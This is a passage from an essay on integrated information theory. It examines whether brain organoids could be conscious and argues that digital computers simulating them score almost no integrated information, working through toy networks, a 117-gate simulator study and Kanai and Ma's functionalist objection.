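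This is a serious worry for organoids, because synchronized bursts are their most noticeable activity. In a 2019 study, Trujillo and colleagues recorded cortical organoids for ten months, and firing rate, burst frequency and synchrony all rose steadily, according to *Progress of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell Technologies to Understand Genetic Epilepsy*. *Spontaneous Cell Cluster Formation in Human iPSC-Derived Neuronal Spheroid Networks* reports that bursts occur in almost every kind of neuron culture, including those of locust and mosquito neurons. *Advances in construction and modeling of functional neural circuits in vitro* attributes them to connections that are too strong and too uniform, and compares them to epileptic activity.

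Two networks of three units show why uniform connections matter under IIT 4.0. In the majority network, each unit turns on if at least two of the three units, counting itself, were on. In the ring, each unit copies the unit before it. In this example, all three units are on.

| | Majority network | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Next state | All on | All on |
| Starting states that lead there | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
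| Intrinsic effect information | 1 ibit | 3 ibits |
| Intrinsic cause information | ¼ ibit | 3 ibits |
| Smallest loss from any cut | 0 | 1 ibit |

A recording of either network would show three units that stay on. In the majority network, replacing one unit's signals with noise makes no difference, because the other two are enough to keep every unit on. The majority network's φs is therefore zero, even though every unit is connected to every other. φs is also zero for each pair and each single unit, so the network contains no complex while all its units are on. In the ring, every cut removes at least one signal that no other unit duplicates.

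The result also depends on the threshold. If one active unit were enough to switch on all three, φs would be above zero when all the units were silent, because each unit's silence would make a difference. By this reasoning, a culture that bursts easily might be more integrated between bursts than during them.

Real cultures are also less uniform than the majority network. Sakaguchi, Ozaki and colleagues found both synchronized and unsynchronized activity in networks grown from organoid cells (*Self-Organized Synchronous Calcium Transients in a Cultured Human Neural Network*, 2019). Kosik describes later recordings in which some neurons fired in a fixed pattern in each burst, while others varied widely between bursts.

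Inhibitory neurons probably help, since they can stop excitation from spreading through the whole network. *GABAergic interneuron diversity and organization* reports that the share of these neurons in cortical organoids reached about 15% by ten months, and that the network's activity became more complex as their share rose. In the organoids described in *NeuroSuite for Long‐Term Functional and Structural Studies of Air‐Liquid Interface Cerebral Organoids*, prolonged, reverberating activity at day 82 was replaced by brief, well-defined events by day 110. The suggested cause is again maturing inhibition.

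Sharf and colleagues' experiment with the sedative diazepam shows that neurons' firing can become much less varied without a similar drop in its amount. The drug left the number of spikes per neuron about the same, but the share of neurons that fired irregularly fell from 42% to 8%, and successive bursts became more alike. It is unknown whether φs changed.

Even in people, large synchronized waves do not always mean that someone is unconscious. Children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, have the strong, slow brain waves normally seen in deep sleep, but they are awake and behave purposefully. *High-voltage, diffuse delta rhythms coincide with wakeful consciousness and complexity* describes this as an apparent exception to the usual link between slow waves and loss of consciousness.

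A better test of an organoid would be to stimulate it in different places and see whether the responses differ. A similar idea underlies the perturbation index that doctors have tried on unresponsive patients. Nadimi and colleagues stimulated each organoid along only one line of electrodes. Their results show that a pulse can engage much of the tissue at once, but not whether the tissue can respond in many different ways.

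### One complex or many

Under the rule of exclusion, even a well-connected organoid might not be a single subject. Tononi and Koch illustrate this with a network of five small, weakly interacting groups. Under the version of the theory they used, each group has a Φ of 0.19 and the whole network has a Φ of 0.03, so there are five small complexes and no large one.

Several features of organoids make such a break-up plausible. Sharf and colleagues found a few strong connections among many weak ones. If the correlations behind these connections reflect causal strength, the tightly connected neurons might form complexes of their own. The active tissue may also be little more than a shell, because oxygen and nutrients do not easily reach the middle of an organoid. Kosik notes that the centre often contains no living cells. Sharf and colleagues found more firing around the edge of their slices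 and suspected the same cause.

The part of an organoid that responds to stimulation can also change within days. On day 7, a pulse engaged about 93% of the electrode array in an organoid that Nadimi and colleagues had never stimulated, but only about 10% in the two they had stimulated in several earlier sessions. The comparison includes only one previously unstimulated organoid. It also does not show that most of the tissue no longer belonged to a complex, because neurons that could have responded still count under IIT, and the repeatedly stimulated organoids still responded strongly to the first pulse of the day.

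Under IIT, even two neurons that affect each other can have a positive Φ, so an organoid does not need several brain regions to have one. Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* that researchers should worry mainly about organoids with several regions, because those that model a single region may lack the integrated architecture that some theories require. This reasoning does not carry over directly to IIT, because more regions could allow a richer structure but could also form separate complexes if the links between them were weak.

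Researchers have joined two organoids with a bundle of axons. *Complex activity and short-term plasticity of human cerebral organoids* reports that slow rhythms in one organoid were linked to the strength of faster rhythms in the other, and that this coupling was stronger than the coupling within each organoid. This is evidence of robust communication, but communication alone does not make the pair one subject under IIT, which treats two people in conversation as two subjects. Tononi and Koch predict that if someone gradually weakened the fibres between the two halves of a human brain, one mind would suddenly become two when the whole brain's Φ fell below that of each half. A joined pair of organoids would have a similar threshold, and researchers cannot tell from rhythms alone which side of it the pair is on.

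### The kidney organoid

The neuroscientific evidence therefore supports only Owen and colleagues' conditional conclusion that an organoid is conscious if and only if it has a global maximum of Φ. They noted that this condition is not specific to the brain, so a kidney organoid with the right causal structure would be conscious too. People take the possibility of consciousness seriously in neural organoids because they resemble brains, but under IIT that resemblance matters only as evidence of causal structure. Owen and colleagues think that IIT's proponents must either accept that kidney organoids could be conscious or hope for proof that only cortical neurons can produce the required maximum.

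Φ comes in degrees, so the choice is less stark than that. Kidney cells also influence one another, and a proponent of IIT could accept that some of them form tiny complexes while predicting much larger ones in neural tissue. A kidney organoid that scored higher than a neural one would be a more serious problem for the theory. Owen and colleagues agree that this would be counterintuitive, and add that a higher score for the neural organoid might suggest that IIT had identified something distinctive about neurons. Theories that require life would treat both organoids differently from a computer, whatever their wiring.

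### The culture that played Pong

Montoya and Montoya (2023) claim in *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* that one culture has already met the condition. The culture was a flat layer of neurons that Kagan and colleagues trained on the video game Pong. Electrodes stimulated one part of it according to the position of the ball, and a computer used the firing in other parts to move the paddle. Montoya and Montoya argue that a Φ "plainly different from 0" can be deduced from the cells' firing rate, and later call it high. As evidence, they point out that the neurons responded to the game in real time and played better with practice. *Brain Organoid Computing* (2025) similarly states that brain organoids count as at least somewhat conscious under IIT.

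Montoya and Montoya did not calculate Φ, and the evidence they cite cannot replace a calculation. A feed-forward network can respond to its inputs and learn, as many image-recognition programs do, but its φs is zero. More generally, Tononi and Koch point out that for any recurrent network, some feed-forward network gives approximately the same outputs for the same inputs over a limited time. A score at Pong, however high, therefore cannot establish that Φ is above zero.

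In the game, the neurons' firing moved the paddle, which affected the stimulation they received next. This loop ran through the computer, however, and IIT treats the computer as background when the candidate is the culture alone. For the culture to meet the theory's conditions, the neurons also had to form loops among themselves. Montoya and Montoya are inconsistent on this point. They reject a rival theory that requires recurrent processing as an explanation of the culture, partly because such processing is "very limited" there. A few small loops would be enough for a positive Φ, but limited recurrence is hard to reconcile with a high one.

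Montoya and Montoya also rely mainly on the 2004 version of IIT, whose measure was less strict. In that version, a one-way chain of four units had a Φ of 10 bits, whereas in IIT 4.0 its φs is zero. They say that the general parts of IIT 4.0 still fit, because neurons are units that researchers can observe and manipulate, but this covers only the first of the six steps in the calculation. Kosik doubts that the experiment showed learning at all and considers its statistical support weak.

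The conclusion may still be true. If IIT is right, two neurons that affect each other, or even one that affects its own next state, could be enough for a complex, and it would be surprising if a living culture contained none. But the same reasoning applies to a culture that has never played a game, so the training adds very little to the argument. The claim that Φ is above zero is also modest.

### How little a small Φ would mean

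Tononi and Koch compare a very small Φ to the heat in matter one degree above absolute zero, which is real but negligible for practical purposes. They think some small group of neurons probably keeps a positive Φ even in deep, dreamless sleep, when people who are woken report no experience. The light sensor mentioned earlier would distinguish only "this rather than not this". It would have no notion of light or dark, because those depend on contrasts with colours, shapes and other things it cannot distinguish.

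Under IIT, a culture with a small Φ would have some experience in this thin sense, but that would not imply that it thinks or has a self. It is hard to judge what counts as a small Φ because the numbers have no familiar scale. Even the six-unit lattice described earlier has a Φ in the thousands, and nobody has calculated the value for a human brain.

Whether an organoid feels pain is a separate question from how much experience it has. According to Owen and colleagues, IIT implies that an organoid feels pain only if its cause–effect structure resembles the one that corresponds to pain in a human brain. A few barely integrated neurons are unlikely to have such a structure, but a larger organoid might, even without a body. Lavazza mentions people who feel pain in a limb they have lost, which shows that pain does not require the body part where it seems to be. He accepts that such pain may depend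 on having once had the limb, and an organoid has never had one.

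## Why does a computer running the same dynamics score almost nothing?

Under IIT, matching an organoid's behaviour perfectly does not raise a computer's score, because the theory applies to the machine's physical parts. The units in its transition probability matrix are transistors, logic gates and memory cells, or perhaps larger groups of them. The score does not depend on what their states represent to a programmer.

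### The machine under the program

In the simulated culture of 100 neurons described earlier, each membrane voltage is a number, typically stored in 32 or 64 of the computer's memory cells, one for each binary digit. Another program could use the same cells to store air temperatures. In the dish, a spike in one neuron changes the voltage of another through a synapse. In the computer, the processor reads the relevant numbers, calculates the current that the synapse would carry, and writes a new voltage into memory, so the cells that store one voltage do not act directly on the cells that store the other.

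The simulated culture also has a transition probability matrix, and in principle someone could calculate Φ from it. The result would be the same as for a real culture with that matrix. Tononi and Koch do not count this value as the computer's own. *What we are is more than what we do* goes further and denies that a simulation has any causal structure, because it is virtual.

Tononi and Koch acknowledge that functionalists have their strongest case here, because a detailed simulation copies all the relevant interactions inside the brain as well as its outward behaviour. They compare it with a simulated star, whose mass is only a number. The comparison can be extended, since the computer has its own mass and bends space-time very slightly, by the same amount whether it simulates a star or a feather. Similarly, IIT bases the computer's consciousness on the small amount of integrated information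 in its own circuits, which hardly changes with what it simulates.

Tononi and Koch compare their argument to two older ones. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined walking through a thinking machine as large as a mill and finding only parts that push one another. John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he does not understand. But Leibniz's visitor would find nothing more in an enlarged brain, so Leibniz's argument alone cannot separate brains from computers, and IIT needs an analysis of the hardware to do so.

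### Few inputs and few outputs

Tononi and Koch suspected that a computer would break up into many tiny complexes because each of its components has so few connections. A logic gate usually has only a handful, whereas a neuron in the cortex receives thousands of synapses. When few connections run between two parts of a system, cutting them tends to make little difference, which keeps φs low. Tononi and Koch expected the tiny complexes to exist at the very fast timescale of the computer's clock.

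This argument is suggestive but incomplete, because the two-unit loop described earlier is a complex even though each unit has only one input and one output. How the units are connected matters at least as much as how many connections they have. *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024) bases the same conclusion on the organization of computers, which it describes as highly modular and typically feed-forward.

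In a note, Tononi and Koch give the extreme case of a Turing machine, the simplest general model of a computer. It has a long tape of symbols and a head that moves along the tape, reading and rewriting one symbol at a time, and it can imitate any digital computer. They suggest that its causal power would lie in the head, which follows one of a few instructions at each step. The symbols on the tape do not act on one another, however rich the tape's contents are.

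### The four gates and their simulator

Findlay and colleagues tested the suspicion by calculation, comparing a system of four logic gates, P, Q, R and S, with a basic stored-program computer of 117 logic gates that simulates it. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, a 2025 research proposal by Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, describes how the computer works and what the analysis found. Both systems consist of simple on–off units, so the same formulas apply to both, and any difference in the results must come from how the units are connected.

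| | PQRS | Computer simulating PQRS |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates for each step of the target | 1 | 8 |
| φs of the whole system | Above 0 | 0 |
| Number of complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ of each complex | High for its size | 6 or less |

The computer goes through the same sequence of states as PQRS for as long as both keep running, only more slowly. Marshall and colleagues report that the result holds across the systems' states, so it does not depend on which of the computer's states is analyzed.

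### One simulated step

In PQRS, the present states of the four gates determine their next states in a single update. The computer needs more than one update to reach the same result.

Four of the computer's units, the data registers P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the present state of the simulation. Other registers hold the program, which is the transition probability matrix of the target system, PQRS, in coded form. PQRS has 16 possible states and each leads to exactly one next state, so the matrix can be stored as 16 rows of four digits, or 64 digits. A multiplexer, a circuit that uses some signals to select among others, combines the state in the data registers with the stored matrix to produce the next state. Buffer units hold the result until the clock lets it into the data registers. The cycle takes eight updates, and the data registers change only at the end.

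Suppose that, in the present state of PQRS, flipping P would change Q after one update. In the computer, flipping P′ does not change Q′ at the next update. The flip first changes what the multiplexer selects, then what the buffers hold, and finally, when the clock enables it, the state of Q′. The computer stores the influence of P on Q as a pattern of digits, which a programmer could rewrite to remove that influence without changing the connections between the gates.

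The computer as a whole can have a φs of zero even though influence eventually travels in a circle, from the data registers through the multiplexer and the buffers and back. A single cut that changes no probability is enough to make φs zero. In a simple design, the clock drives the other units but none of them acts on the clock, so cutting every possible connection from the rest of the machine to the clock changes no probability. The same is true of the stored program, unless the program rewrites itself.

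This does not rule out a large complex elsewhere in the machine. Marshall and colleagues say there is none because the machine has bottlenecks, which are central pathways or components that most causal influence has to pass through.

### A computer with seven units

A machine of seven on–off units can simulate the two-unit loop, in which A and B copy each other. It loses the loop's causal links much as a computer does, and it is small enough to check by hand.

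| Units | What they do at each update |
|---|---|
| Clock: K and L | L copies K, and K takes the opposite of L's state |
| Program: M | Keeps its state |
| Buffers: a and b | If M is on, a copies B′ and b copies A′. If M is off, a copies A′ and b copies B′ |
| Data registers: A′ and B′ | If K and L are both on, A′ copies a and B′ copies b. Otherwise, both keep their states |

With M on, the machine takes four updates to simulate one step of the loop, from 10 to 01.

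| Update | Clock (K, L) | Buffers (a, b) | Data registers (A′, B′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 01 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 00 | 01 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 01 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 | 01 | 10 |
| 4 | 01 | 01 | 01 |

After four more updates, the registers return to 10, as the loop would. But the formulas for φs give very different results for the machine than for the loop.

| Set of units | φs |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0 |
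| A′ and B′ | 0 |
| A′, B′, a and b | 0 |
| A′ alone, or B′ alone | 1 ibit when the clock reads 00 or 10, otherwise 0 |
| M alone | 1 ibit |
| K and L | 2 ibits |

The set of registers and buffers comes closest to the original loop, since influence can run from A′ to b to B′ to a and back to A′. But the registers take in the buffers' states in only one update out of four, and so never in two successive updates. For φs to be above zero, a system must be irreducible both in its causes, which depend on the previous update, and in its effects, which depend on the next one. Cutting the connections from the buffers to the registers therefore makes no difference to the system's causes, its effects, or both.

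The remaining units are those that hold their own state and the two that make up the clock. The clock's units form a loop with the same φs as the loop the machine is simulating. They would form it whatever the machine simulated, because the clock only keeps time.

Turning M off makes the machine simulate a different target, two unconnected switches that each hold their own position. The target's φs falls from 2 ibits to zero, but the machine's values in the last table all stay the same.

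All these values are calculated with a single update as the time step. Someone looking only at every fourth update would see A′ and B′ copying each other, so the values could depend heavily on the choice of grain. Marshall and colleagues report that the 117-unit computer does not reproduce its target's causal structure at larger grains either.

### A second program

Findlay and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their larger machine, reprogramming it to simulate WXYZ, another four-unit system, which follows Rule 110. Under this rule, each unit's next state depends on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. If all three are the same, or if only the left neighbour is on, the unit is off next. Otherwise it is on.

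WXYZ and PQRS have substantially different cause–effect structures. The computer simulated WXYZ faithfully, but Marshall and colleagues report that its own complexes remained "simple and stereotyped". They call this a double dissociation because the computer has the same function as PQRS but a different causal structure, and its causal structure stays much the same when it runs another program with a different function.

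The second program strengthens the case considerably. With only one target, PQRS might have been hard to reproduce, and a functionalist could have hoped that the computer would match some other system better. If the computer's causal structure hardly changes with the program, looking for a better program is unlikely to help. Two targets of four units are a small sample, so the general conclusion depends mostly on the explanation that a program changes what the registers contain but not how they are connected.

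### From 117 gates to a real computer

Findlay and colleagues want to extend their conclusion to far larger machines, including one that simulates a human brain. Marshall and colleagues argue for the extension in two steps. First, a designer can enlarge the computer's memory and program without limit, so in principle the same architecture can simulate any target to any precision. Second, they argue that the features that break up the small computer persist at every size.

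The figures for 117 units come from calculation, but the claim about larger computers is inferred from their architecture. Part of that argument is very strong. If any part of a machine acts on the rest but nothing acts on that part, the φs of the whole machine is zero, however many gates it has. Real processors do not always have this form. Many slow their clocks when they run hot, for example, so something does act on the clock, and the φs of the whole processor may be slightly above zero.

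The claim that no large part of the computer is highly integrated depends more on the bottlenecks. To see how severe their effect can be, suppose a machine consists of two blocks of 50 units each, and the units follow their rules without error. The units within a block may be connected in any way, but only one connection runs from each block to the other, and the unit that receives it just copies the sender.

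- Cutting the single connection from one block to the other loses at most 1 ibit.
- There could have been 50 × 50 = 2,500 connections in that direction, so the loss per possible connection is at most 1/2,500 of an ibit.
- IIT uses the cut with the lowest loss per possible connection, so the cut it uses cannot have a higher figure than this.
- No cut through 100 units can sever more than 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible connections.
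- φs is therefore at most 9,900 ÷ 2,500, which is just under 4 ibits.

The limit stays below 4 ibits however large the two blocks are. The intrinsic effect information of 100 such units could be as high as 100 ibits, so nearly all of it would not count as integrated. Under the exclusion rule, any cluster whose φs exceeds 4 ibits inside a block would then exclude the whole machine.

This calculation supports the idea that size does not overcome a bottleneck, but it does not show that every part of a real computer has a bottleneck this narrow. A simulation of ten million neurons would probably run on many processors at once, each with its own memory and internal loops. Tononi and Koch think that if transistors are the units, a large complex is very unlikely to form within one computer, let alone across all the computers on the internet. Nobody has checked this by calculating φs for a commercial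 processor.

The small computer also differs from any practical simulation of neurons because it stores its target's complete matrix. For n on–off units that each follow a fixed rule, the matrix takes n × 2ⁿ digits, which is 64 for PQRS but more than 10³² for a culture of 100 neurons, too many for any memory to hold. A working simulation of a culture instead stores a short set of equations and solves them with arithmetic circuits, as the 100-neuron program described earlier does. Those circuits are laid out differently from the ones that Findlay and colleagues analysed. They may well break up in the same way, since a clock still drives them and their results still pass through shared memory, but the calculation for 117 gates does not include them.

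Findlay and colleagues are a little more cautious about this case. In their abstract, they say they have demonstrated that, under IIT, a digital computer could simulate human behaviour without the experience, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain". The "possibly" applies to simulating neurons, which is what an organoid simulation would have to do.

In newer work on IIT, Marshall and colleagues describe some indeterminism as essential, because a system must leave open alternative states for itself. *Only what exists can cause* (2022), whose later revision adds the PQRS experiment, requires something similar of the smallest units. PQRS and its simulator are both deterministic. If the requirement is strict, it counts against PQRS as well as the computer, and the comparison needs repeating with noisy units.

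Marshall and colleagues plan to add controlled randomness to both a target and its simulator. For an organoid, this would probably widen the gap between its score and the computer's, because living neurons are noisy and engineers design digital circuits to be as reliable as possible. The random numbers in a simulation don't obviously close that gap, since a program usually produces them by a fixed procedure.

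The conclusion covers only conventional digital computers. Marshall and colleagues exclude from it quantum computers and chips that physically imitate networks of neurons, and *Only what exists can cause* does the same in a note.

### What "almost nothing" means

The 117-unit computer as a whole has a φs of exactly zero, so under IIT it has no experience of its own. The section title includes "almost" because 24 fragments of the computer have a φs above zero. *Only what exists can cause* gives memory registers and the clock as examples of these fragments, and describes the computer as an aggregate of "dust".

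Each fragment has a Φ of at most 6 ibits, which is comparable to the two-unit loop's 4 ibits and far below the Φ of the six-unit lattice described earlier. The 24 values sum to at most 144 ibits, but that sum is not the Φ of any system, because the fragments are separate complexes with no shared experience.

If the argument about larger computers is right, a machine with billions of transistors would have far more fragments but no large one. The fragments would also be very brief. Tononi and Koch suggest that human experience has a temporal grain of about 100 milliseconds. A processor running at three billion cycles per second completes 300 million cycles in that time.

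*Only what exists can cause* also concludes that if the computer does not exist as a single entity in its own right, it cannot cause anything as one. Suppose that a simulated culture learned to play Pong as the living one did. A causal analysis of a paddle movement would find many separate chains of events, some linking individual transistors in a memory register, but no single subject that moved the paddle. A programmer could still usefully explain the movement by referring to the simulated neurons, but IIT's proponents regard such explanations as true only from an observer's point of view.

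According to *Only what exists can cause*, the fragments' cause–effect structures would also be the same whichever system the computer simulated. This claim may be slightly too strong, because the digit in a memory cell changes as the simulation runs, and a cell that is on has slightly different causes and effects from one that is off. But the cell would hold that digit in the same way if the computer were simulating the weather. If a simulated organoid passed from rest into a seizure-like burst, the digits in memory would change, but the computer would still consist of the same kinds of tiny, unconnected complexes.

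## Could the simulated neurons count as the units?

IIT's conclusion about the computer depends on treating gates and memory cells as the units. A functionalist can object that simulated neurons are equally good candidates. An experimenter could change the memory of a running simulation so that one simulated neuron fires. Over the following simulated milliseconds, the other simulated neurons would respond as the corresponding cells in the organoid would. The experimenter could repeat this for every combination of firing and silent neurons and use the results to fill in a transition probability matrix. If the simulation were perfect, this matrix would be the same as the organoid's, and it would come from actual interventions on a physical machine. Since IIT holds that the matrix fully describes a system's causal power, the simulated neurons should apparently have the same Φ as the living ones.

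The answer to this objection has to come from IIT's rules about which groups of parts can serve as a single unit. It isn't enough to point out that a simulated neuron consists of many smaller parts, since a living neuron does too.

The two matrices also match only at the grain the program models. The 100-neuron program described earlier tracks voltages, ion channels and synapses, but not individual proteins. If φs in the organoid were highest among its proteins, that program would have modelled the wrong units. A functionalist could fix this by adding detail to the simulation, so the mismatch doesn't defeat the objection.

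### Averages and closed boxes

An investigator builds a larger unit by choosing a group of small units, a number of small time steps, and a rule that turns the group's states over those steps into a single state. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2018) describes two kinds of rule.

Under an averaging rule, the state of the larger unit depends only on how many of its parts are on. For example, a pair might count as on only when both parts are on. Averaging suits parts that are roughly alike, such as neurons of the same type in a tight cluster.

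Under a closed-box rule, the state of the larger unit is the state of one output part at the end of the step, and the other parts are hidden. Marshall and his co-authors give the example of a simplified neuron. Its synapses pass signals to the cell body, which passes them to the place where spikes start. Treated as a closed box, the neuron is on if it spikes and off otherwise. Averaging over such different parts would obscure what each one does.

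Erik Hoel, working with Tononi and others, showed in 2013 and 2016 that a larger grain can have more causal power than a smaller one, even though it leaves out detail. Noise and redundancy lower a system's integrated information, and a group of unreliable parts can behave more reliably than any one of them. Closed boxes can also increase integration, because they may be tightly connected to one another even when their parts are not.

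Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*, give three examples that use the φs of IIT 4.0.

| Small units | How they are grouped | φs of each group's own parts | Highest φs among small units | φs with larger units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One pair | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.788 |
| 4 | Two pairs, averaged | 0.044 | 0.044 | 1.004 |
| 8 | Two closed boxes of four | 0.030 | 0.135 | 1.118 |

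In the four-unit example, the units are A, B, C and D. A has a 5% chance of turning on if all the others are off, and this rises to 85% if both C and D are on. Turning on only C or only D makes no difference to A. B responds to C and D in the same way, as do C and D to A and B. If the investigator treats A and B as one unit and C and D as another, each on only when both its parts are on, these two larger units tend to copy each other, much like the two-unit loop described earlier.

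*Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) revises φs to take more account of whether a system has alternative states available to it. Under the revised measure, a larger unit can still score higher than its parts, depending on how deterministic the system is.

### The rule that a unit must be integrated

If investigators could group elements into units however they liked, they could make separate systems look like one. Suppose one unit consists of a neuron from each of two people's brains, and a second unit consists of another neuron from each brain. If the neurons within each brain influence each other, the two units will seem to interact strongly, although nothing connects the two people.

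Marshall and colleagues use a four-unit version of this case in *Intrinsic units* and call the result building something out of nothing. Each small unit has a φs of 0.024 alone, and a pair of unconnected units has a φs of zero. Adding a very weak connection raises the pair's φs to 0.005, still less than that of a single unit. The pair qualifies as a unit only when the connection is much stronger.

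To qualify as a unit, a group must have a φs that is above zero and higher than that of any system an investigator could build from some or all of its parts at the same or a finer time step. This requirement is weaker than the one for a complex, which must also have a higher φs than every overlapping set that extends beyond it. A unit doesn't have to meet that further condition because it only has to be a proper part of a subject, not a subject itself.

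Two further restrictions matter for computers. Every unit must have exactly two states, because additional states would reintroduce the causal power of its small parts. Two units in the same system also may not share parts.

Units can't share parts of the background either. During a long time step, parts outside the system may carry influence from one unit to another. The investigator assigns each of these parts to one unit and replaces any signals it receives from the other units, or from background parts assigned to them, with noise. As a result, the influences of several units can be combined only inside a unit.

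### Drawing boxes in the seven-unit machine

The seven-unit machine from the previous section shows how much these rules matter. It simulates the two-unit loop. When the program unit M is on, buffer a carries the state of register B′ to A′, and buffer b carries the state of A′ to B′.

If we look at the registers only once every four updates, they copy each other just as the units of the loop do. The table shows the results of applying the 2026 rules when the clock reads 10 and M is on.

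| Candidate | Do its units qualify? | φs |
|---|---|---|
| Two boxes, A′ with a and B′ with b, over four updates | No | Would be 2 ibits |
| A′ and B′ as two units, over four updates | Yes | About 0.44 ibits |
| A′ alone, over one update | Yes | 1 ibit |

The two boxes reproduce the loop perfectly. Each box takes the state of its register, and after four updates each has copied the other's state. If the boxes could count as units, the pair would have a φs of 2 ibits, the same as the simulated loop. But A′ does not act on buffer a while M is on, so a box containing both has a φs of zero and cannot be a unit.

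The other option is to treat the registers as the units and leave everything else in the background. Buffer b is assigned to A′, whose influence it carries, and buffer a is assigned to B′. M controls both buffers but can be assigned to only one register. If it is assigned to A′, buffer a receives noise in place of M's signal. Half the time it copies B′, and the other half it copies noise, which matches B′ half the time. Its copy is right 75% of the time, so the pair's φs falls to 0.75 × log₂(0.75 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.44 ibits. This is less than the 1 ibit that A′ has alone, so the registers remain separate complexes. At the other clock readings, the registers either do not qualify as four-update units or have a φs of zero together.

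### Register P′ and the simulated neuron

The 117-unit computer has the same problem on a larger scale. Marshall and colleagues briefly give two reasons in their 2025 proposal why it fails to reproduce its target's causal structure at larger grains: its valid larger units do not correspond to the parts of the target, and its bottlenecks prevent any complex with a high Φ. We can use the rules in *Intrinsic units* to work out why the register P′ cannot stand in for P, one of the four gates that the computer simulates.

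In the target, gate P itself combines the signals from other gates, whereas in the computer the multiplexer does this for all four registers and P′ only holds the result. Neither of the two ways to deal with this difference gives P′ the causal role of P.

- If the investigator puts the multiplexer in a box with P′, the other three registers can't have it in theirs. The box must also have a higher φs than P′ has alone, which is hard to achieve when P′ takes in a new state only once every eight updates.
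- If the investigator leaves the multiplexer in the background, each of its parts must go with a single register. Any part that combines signals from several registers then receives noise from all but one of them, so the computer no longer calculates the right next state.

A simulated neuron in a realistic program is an even weaker candidate. The memory cells that hold the digits of its voltage do not act directly on one another, so together they have a φs of zero, as a set of unconnected switches would. The processor's arithmetic circuits do link the digits, but the same circuits update every simulated neuron in turn and so can't belong to all of them. Giving each simulated neuron its own circuits could remove this obstacle, but that would change the hardware rather than the program.

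This reasoning explains why simulated neurons would not count as the units on a conventional computer, but it does not replace a calculation. Nobody has searched all the possible larger units of a real processor.

### Kanai and Ma's objection

Ryota Kanai of the Tokyo company Araya and the philosopher Shuqin Ma challenged IIT's choice of units in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (June 2026). They defend a version of functionalism that shares some of IIT's concerns. They agree that an observer's labels cannot make a system conscious, and they also reject the idea that matching inputs and outputs is enough for consciousness.

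Their theory builds on canonical functionalism, which Kanai and Ma (2026) had proposed a month earlier. Canonical functionalism treats two internal states as the same if they would produce the same future behaviour for every possible series of inputs. It cannot distinguish a recurrent network from an enormous lookup table that gives the same outputs. The June version therefore also compares what happens inside the system when someone intervenes on its parts.

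One of their examples has two variables, x and y. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y takes the old value of x, flipped if the input is on. A machine with two registers that update each other this way has the same internal organization. A feed-forward circuit with new gates for every time step can give the same outputs, but no single part of it plays the role of y throughout. An experimenter would have to intervene on many gates at once to imitate holding y fixed, so the circuit fails Kanai and Ma's test.

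A way of dividing up a system's states is the system's own only if the divisions are physically real and respond lawfully to interventions, and the present state and input are enough to determine the next state. Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends only on such organization, two systems with the same organization are equally conscious. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions. The proof is useful for specifying what a simulation would have to share with a brain or an organoid.

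Their case against IIT's verdict on simulations can be set out as five claims:

1. Whatever matters for consciousness must belong to the system itself.
2. IIT's argument about computers takes hardware elements as the units, and this is already a choice made from outside.
3. A unit could instead be a combination of hardware elements, such as a mixture of several physical variables.
4. A system might be conscious at more than one grain at once.
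5. A simulation with the right organization at its own larger grain could therefore be conscious there, whatever is true of its transistors.

IIT's proponents accept the first claim. The second is only partly fair. IIT starts from the smallest parts that someone can observe and manipulate, then searches all the larger groupings that its rules allow. The calculation doesn't depend on calling the machine a digital computer. But the published analysis of the 117-unit machine starts from logic gates, although real gates are made of transistors, which are made of still smaller things.

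Kanai and Ma are right that the choice of variables matters a great deal. In the two-unit loop, A and B copy each other and φs is 2 ibits. One could also describe the loop by the state of A and whether A and B differ. Each step swaps the states of A and B, so whether they differ never changes. This new variable affects A, but A does not affect it, so φs is zero.

Both descriptions capture everything the loop does, but only one gives a complex. IIT rules out the second description because both of its variables depend on A, and two units may not share a part. Kanai and Ma would allow such mixtures in principle but leave open which set of variables is right. Without a rule for choosing the variables, φs has no definite value. Their objection therefore shows that IIT's rule needs a defence more than it shows that the rule is wrong.

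### The dispute over exclusion

Kanai and Ma argue that whether a simulation can be conscious depends on whether exclusion is true, though they do not claim that it is false. This overstates exclusion's role in IIT's verdict. If IIT allowed the two boxes in the seven-unit machine as units, they would have a φs of 2 ibits, compared with 1 ibit for a register alone, and exclusion would select the simulated loop over the separate registers.

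The same would be true of a simulated organoid with a high φs, since the only competing complexes in the computer's hardware are tiny. The simulated neurons don't qualify as units because units must be integrated and share no parts. Dropping exclusion while keeping that requirement would not make them qualify.

Exclusion across grains is open to dispute. *Intrinsic units* defends it partly by what it would explain. People see smooth motion in a film shown at 30 frames per second, but they do not experience the individual spikes of their neurons. If only one grain counts, and its time step is around 30 milliseconds, faster events in the brain can affect behaviour without appearing in experience. Exclusion would also explain why individual people are conscious while nations are not. Without it, one brain could contain a huge number of overlapping subjects built from the same cells.

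The step from the axiom to this conclusion is weaker. According to the axiom, every experience is definite, containing what it contains and nothing more. If a second subject existed at another grain of the same brain, it would not change the first subject's experience, and neither subject could detect the other by introspection. Each experience would still be definite. Ruling out the second subject therefore requires IIT's principle of maximal existence as well as the axiom.

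Kanai and Ma's theory does not use that principle and has no replacement for it. They call the choice of grain an open problem and suggest that a measure such as integrated information might eventually solve it. Their theorem applies only once the grain is settled, so it does not show that a simulated organoid would be conscious. If several grains can be conscious at once, an organoid might also contain several overlapping subjects, and the question of whether it has an experience would no longer have a single answer.

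### IIT on a virtual machine

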